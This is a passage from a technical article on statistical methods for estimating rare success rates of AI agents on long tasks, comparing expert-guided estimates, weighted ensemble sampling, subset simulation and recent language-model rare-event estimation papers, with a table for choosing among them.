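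The evaluator should compute a separate estimate from the second expert's labels. Suppose the first expert passes 140 of the 200 messages and the second passes 120, with each expert's passes spread evenly over the 20 steps. The step rates are then 0.7 and 0.6, and the task estimates differ by a factor of (7/6)²⁰, or about 22, even if the experts agreed on 90% of the labels. Both experts judged the same messages, so sampling error can't explain the difference. If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, the evaluator should not use either.

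To create the easier version, the evaluator can start the agent with the first 15 steps already done or give it a smaller goal. An agent with a step rate of 0.7 completes five steps 17% of the time, which is often enough to measure with full runs. If the full-run rate falls outside the interval around the guided estimate, the evaluator should discard the estimate for the long task too, since the same errors would compound over more steps. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Seventeen successes in 100 runs are compatible with true rates from 11% to 26%, and if the same error recurs in every group of five steps, the 20-step estimate could still be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

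The last check repeats the guided runs, but the evaluator picks at random among the useful messages instead of taking the best. If the average is much lower, by more than chance can explain, the evaluator should replace the original estimate with the new one. A version that takes less compute compares only the next step after two different useful messages. If both branches were equally good, counts as far apart as 8 of 10 and 2 of 10 would occur only about 2% of the time.

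### Copying the runs that have advanced

These checks can expose a bad estimate, but passing them does not make the product unbiased. Højmark and colleagues recommended rare-event sampling for tasks that do not divide neatly into milestones. They named weighted ensemble sampling as a technique that evaluators might adapt, but they did not try it.

Weighted ensemble sampling is a splitting method, which means that it copies simulations that are getting close to the rare event. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 to study how a molecule binds to a receptor, a process in which most simulated molecules simply drift away. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to generated text. For an agent, the same algorithm would work like this:

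1. Start N runs of the task and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. Let every run continue unaided to a checkpoint, for example five more messages.
3. Sort the runs into groups by how far they seem to have got, and add up the weights in each group.
4. Decide how many runs each group should have next, with at least one for every group that contains any.
5. Fill each group by drawing from its current runs, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Divide the group's total weight equally among the runs drawn.
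6. Repeat from step 2 until all runs have ended, then add up the weights of the successful ones.

The estimate is unbiased because copying leaves each run's expected weight unchanged. Suppose a run has weight w in a group with total weight W, and the group gets n places. The run fills n × w/W of them on average, and each copy has weight W/n, so the copies have an expected total weight of w.

A small example has two stages, each of which the agent passes 1 time in 10, so the task succeeds 1% of the time. The evaluator starts 20 runs, and after the first stage two have advanced. Each group then gets ten places:

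| Group | Runs before copying | Weight of each | Total weight | Runs after copying | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Not advanced | 18 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.09 |

If one of the ten advanced runs passes the second stage, the estimate is 0.01, or 1%. In another task, a run that had not advanced might still succeed by recovering or finding a different route, which would add 0.09 to the estimate. The method therefore counts repaired mistakes and unexpected solutions, which multiplying milestone or step rates leaves out.

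With 20 ordinary runs, the chance of seeing no success is 82% and the standard deviation of the estimate is 2.2 percentage points. Copying reduces these to 43% and 1.3 points for the same amount of computing. The advantage grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has four such stages, so the agent succeeds 1 time in 10,000. If an evaluator starts 200 runs and always gives half the places to the leading group, the standard deviation is about 59% of the true rate. Matching that would take 28,000 ordinary runs, which at $10 a run would cost $280,000 instead of $2,000 (own calculation).

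Those figures assume that all runs in a group have the same chance of success. But copies of a run share its good and bad decisions, as with the seven poor solutions that distorted the milestone estimate for agent_script. The copies are therefore not independent evidence, and the real precision will be lower. An evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times from fresh starts and calculate the standard error from the differences between repetitions.

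An agent's next message depends on its whole transcript, so the method also has to work for processes with memory. *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* (Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman, 2008) shows that it does, provided that each copy keeps the full history of the original. One test used a random walk on a grid, in which the walker is more likely to step to the neighbouring points it has visited least. The walker started next to one wall, and the test estimated how often it would reach a second wall 15 steps away before touching the first. Weighted ensemble sampling gave 10.865% and ordinary simulation gave 10.854%, a difference within the sampling error. Another test changed the number of groups at random before every round of copying, and the results still agreed with those from fixed groups.

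### Subset simulation and hand-picked branches

Subset simulation, an engineering method that Højmark's team describes as closely related to milestones, also moves a population of runs through increasingly difficult levels. At each level it discards every run that falls short and records the share that remains, then multiplies these shares at the end. To refill the population, it makes random changes to the surviving runs and keeps a change only if the result still passes the level. For an agent, a change could be rewinding a run to a random message and having the agent continue from there.

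These changes make the population more varied than plain copying does, which would help when only a few runs survive. But multiplying the shares of runs that pass each level gives the task success rate only if every successful run passes every level. A weighted ensemble doesn't require this, because it keeps some runs that have fallen behind and gives them the weight of the runs it removes.

The Expert Completion Ratio follows a single hand-picked branch, and its estimate comes from the expert's counts. In a weighted ensemble, the agent writes every message unaided and an expert only scores the partial runs. The evaluator uses these scores to choose which runs to copy, but calculates the final estimate only from the weights and whether each run completes the task.

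An expert's mistakes therefore have very different effects in the two methods. In the two-stage example, the expert might mark five of the 20 runs as advanced when only two are. In rare-event sampling, those five runs have a total weight of 0.25, so each of the ten copies has a weight of 0.025. On average, four copies come from the two runs that really advanced, and 0.4 copies pass the second stage. The expected estimate is 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01, or 1%, which is still right. The Expert Completion Ratio would record 5/20 for the first stage and, if the expert continued from a run that really had advanced, about 1/10 for the second, giving an estimate of about 2.5%.

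Wrong scores still make the estimate less precise. If the expert overlooks a run that has advanced, the run stays in the larger group and may be dropped before the next checkpoint. If it survives and succeeds, it adds a large weight. The estimate is then usually too low and occasionally far too high, so doing the procedure once could easily mislead an evaluator, even though the estimate is right on average. The expert must also score each run before seeing how it continues, because copying runs already known to succeed would bias the result.

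Scoring 200 runs at three checkpoints takes 600 judgements, or ten hours at a minute each. Since errors in the scores do not bias the estimate, an AI judge could do the scoring with less risk than in the Expert Completion Ratio. For some tasks, a simple program might be enough, such as one that counts how many computers on a network the agent controls.

### Rare events in language models

In 2026, several groups published methods for estimating rare events in language models. Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensemble sampling on single responses to a fixed prompt, such as a story that turns toxic. They grouped partial responses using the model's internal activations, which contain early signs of how a response will end, instead of an expert's score. They proved that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and derived a formula showing that its variance falls when the partial responses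 in each group have similar chances of ending in the event. They also showed that the same samples can give an unbiased estimate for a different definition of the event. Likewise, an evaluator who changed the grading rule for an agent's task could regrade the finished runs instead of repeating them.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) contains the most extensive comparison with known probabilities. Yang, Mittal and colleagues train a copy of a model to produce the rare event often, then correct for the change with importance weights. Most of their 319 events are the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The true probability of such an event is easy to calculate because the model assigns the token a probability at every position, whether or not it chooses that token.

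For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method needed 128 samples after training to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. With training included, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The gain was much smaller when the event required three tokens. The method was then at most 35 times as efficient if the tokens had to appear in a fixed order, and at most 11 times if they could appear in any order. These events were also less rare, which leaves less room for improvement. For those more common than 1 in 10,000, ordinary sampling was more efficient.

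Yang and colleagues also tried a relative of weighted ensemble sampling that repeatedly copied the most promising partial texts. On ten events with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, it was 0.87 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, because most of the copies came from a few beginnings. Reserving places for every group should reduce this problem, but an evaluator should still record how many of the original runs have surviving descendants.

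Three other groups used different approaches. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) sample responses from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026) repeatedly rewrite the ends of short stories, favour versions with an unusual property, such as being hard to read, and then correct for that preference. Parulekar and Liu (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026) apply a splitting method to a model's internal activations to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely output on random inputs. The table compares the results. The figures in the first two rows come from Yang's team, which tested Dorman's method on its own events.

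| Work | Method | Probabilities | Accuracy or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Importance sampling | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Dorman and colleagues | Rewriting the ends of texts | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 70 million | Within a factor of 1.6 down to 1 in 87,000; estimates of zero from 1 in 560,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | Splitting on activations | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Less bias than the best rival, but more scatter between tokens |
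| Yang and colleagues | Importance sampling | Down to 1 in a billion | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15, for events below 1 in 10 million |

The best competing method in Parulekar and Liu's tests tends to overestimate, and it did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. The comparison with that penalty may be more relevant for a dangerous task.

None of these tests involved an agent that takes actions over many steps, and the importance sampling methods may not extend to one. These methods weight each run by a product of probability ratios, one for each token. If the altered model made each token of a successful run 1% more likely, the correction would be a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and about 10⁴³ over 10,000. At that length, small differences between runs would produce enormous differences in weight. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids these ratios because it never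 alters the agent. It also works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable, as long as the evaluator can save and copy the environment.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) copy and remove partial runs of multi-step agents in simulated online shopping, science experiments and crafting. They make more copies of runs for which a separate model predicts higher future reward. However, the procedure deliberately favours high rewards to improve the agent's performance, so the share of successes among the final runs would overstate how often the agent succeeds unaided. The work does show that researchers can run and copy many agent environments in parallel, which a weighted ensemble would require.

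### Choosing a method

An evaluator can begin with about 30 full runs. If the true success rate is 5%, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The choice after that depends on how rare success seems to be, how the task is built and how much time an expert has:

| Likely success rate | Task structure | Expert time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Any | None | More full runs |
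| Below 5% | Every route passes the same checkable subtasks in the same order | A few hours to define the subtasks | Milestones, continuing from the agent's own runs |
| Below 5% | Several routes or repairable mistakes, in an environment the evaluator can copy | About ten hours for 200 runs, or little with automatic scores | Weighted ensemble sampling |
| Below 5% | Many moderately hard steps and few repairable mistakes | At least three hours per guided run | Expert Completion Ratio, with the four checks |
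| Below 5% | One very hard step | Enough to identify the step | Many more samples at that step |
| No success at any milestone | Every route passes the same subtasks in the same order | A few hours to prepare starting points | An upper bound from the failures |

Expert best-of-N is not in the table because it does not give a usable success rate.

Nobody appears to have published a test of weighted ensemble sampling for measuring an agent's success rate. An evaluator who wants to use it should first try it on a task where the agent succeeds 5% to 10% of the time, and compare its estimate with the success rate from a few hundred full runs.
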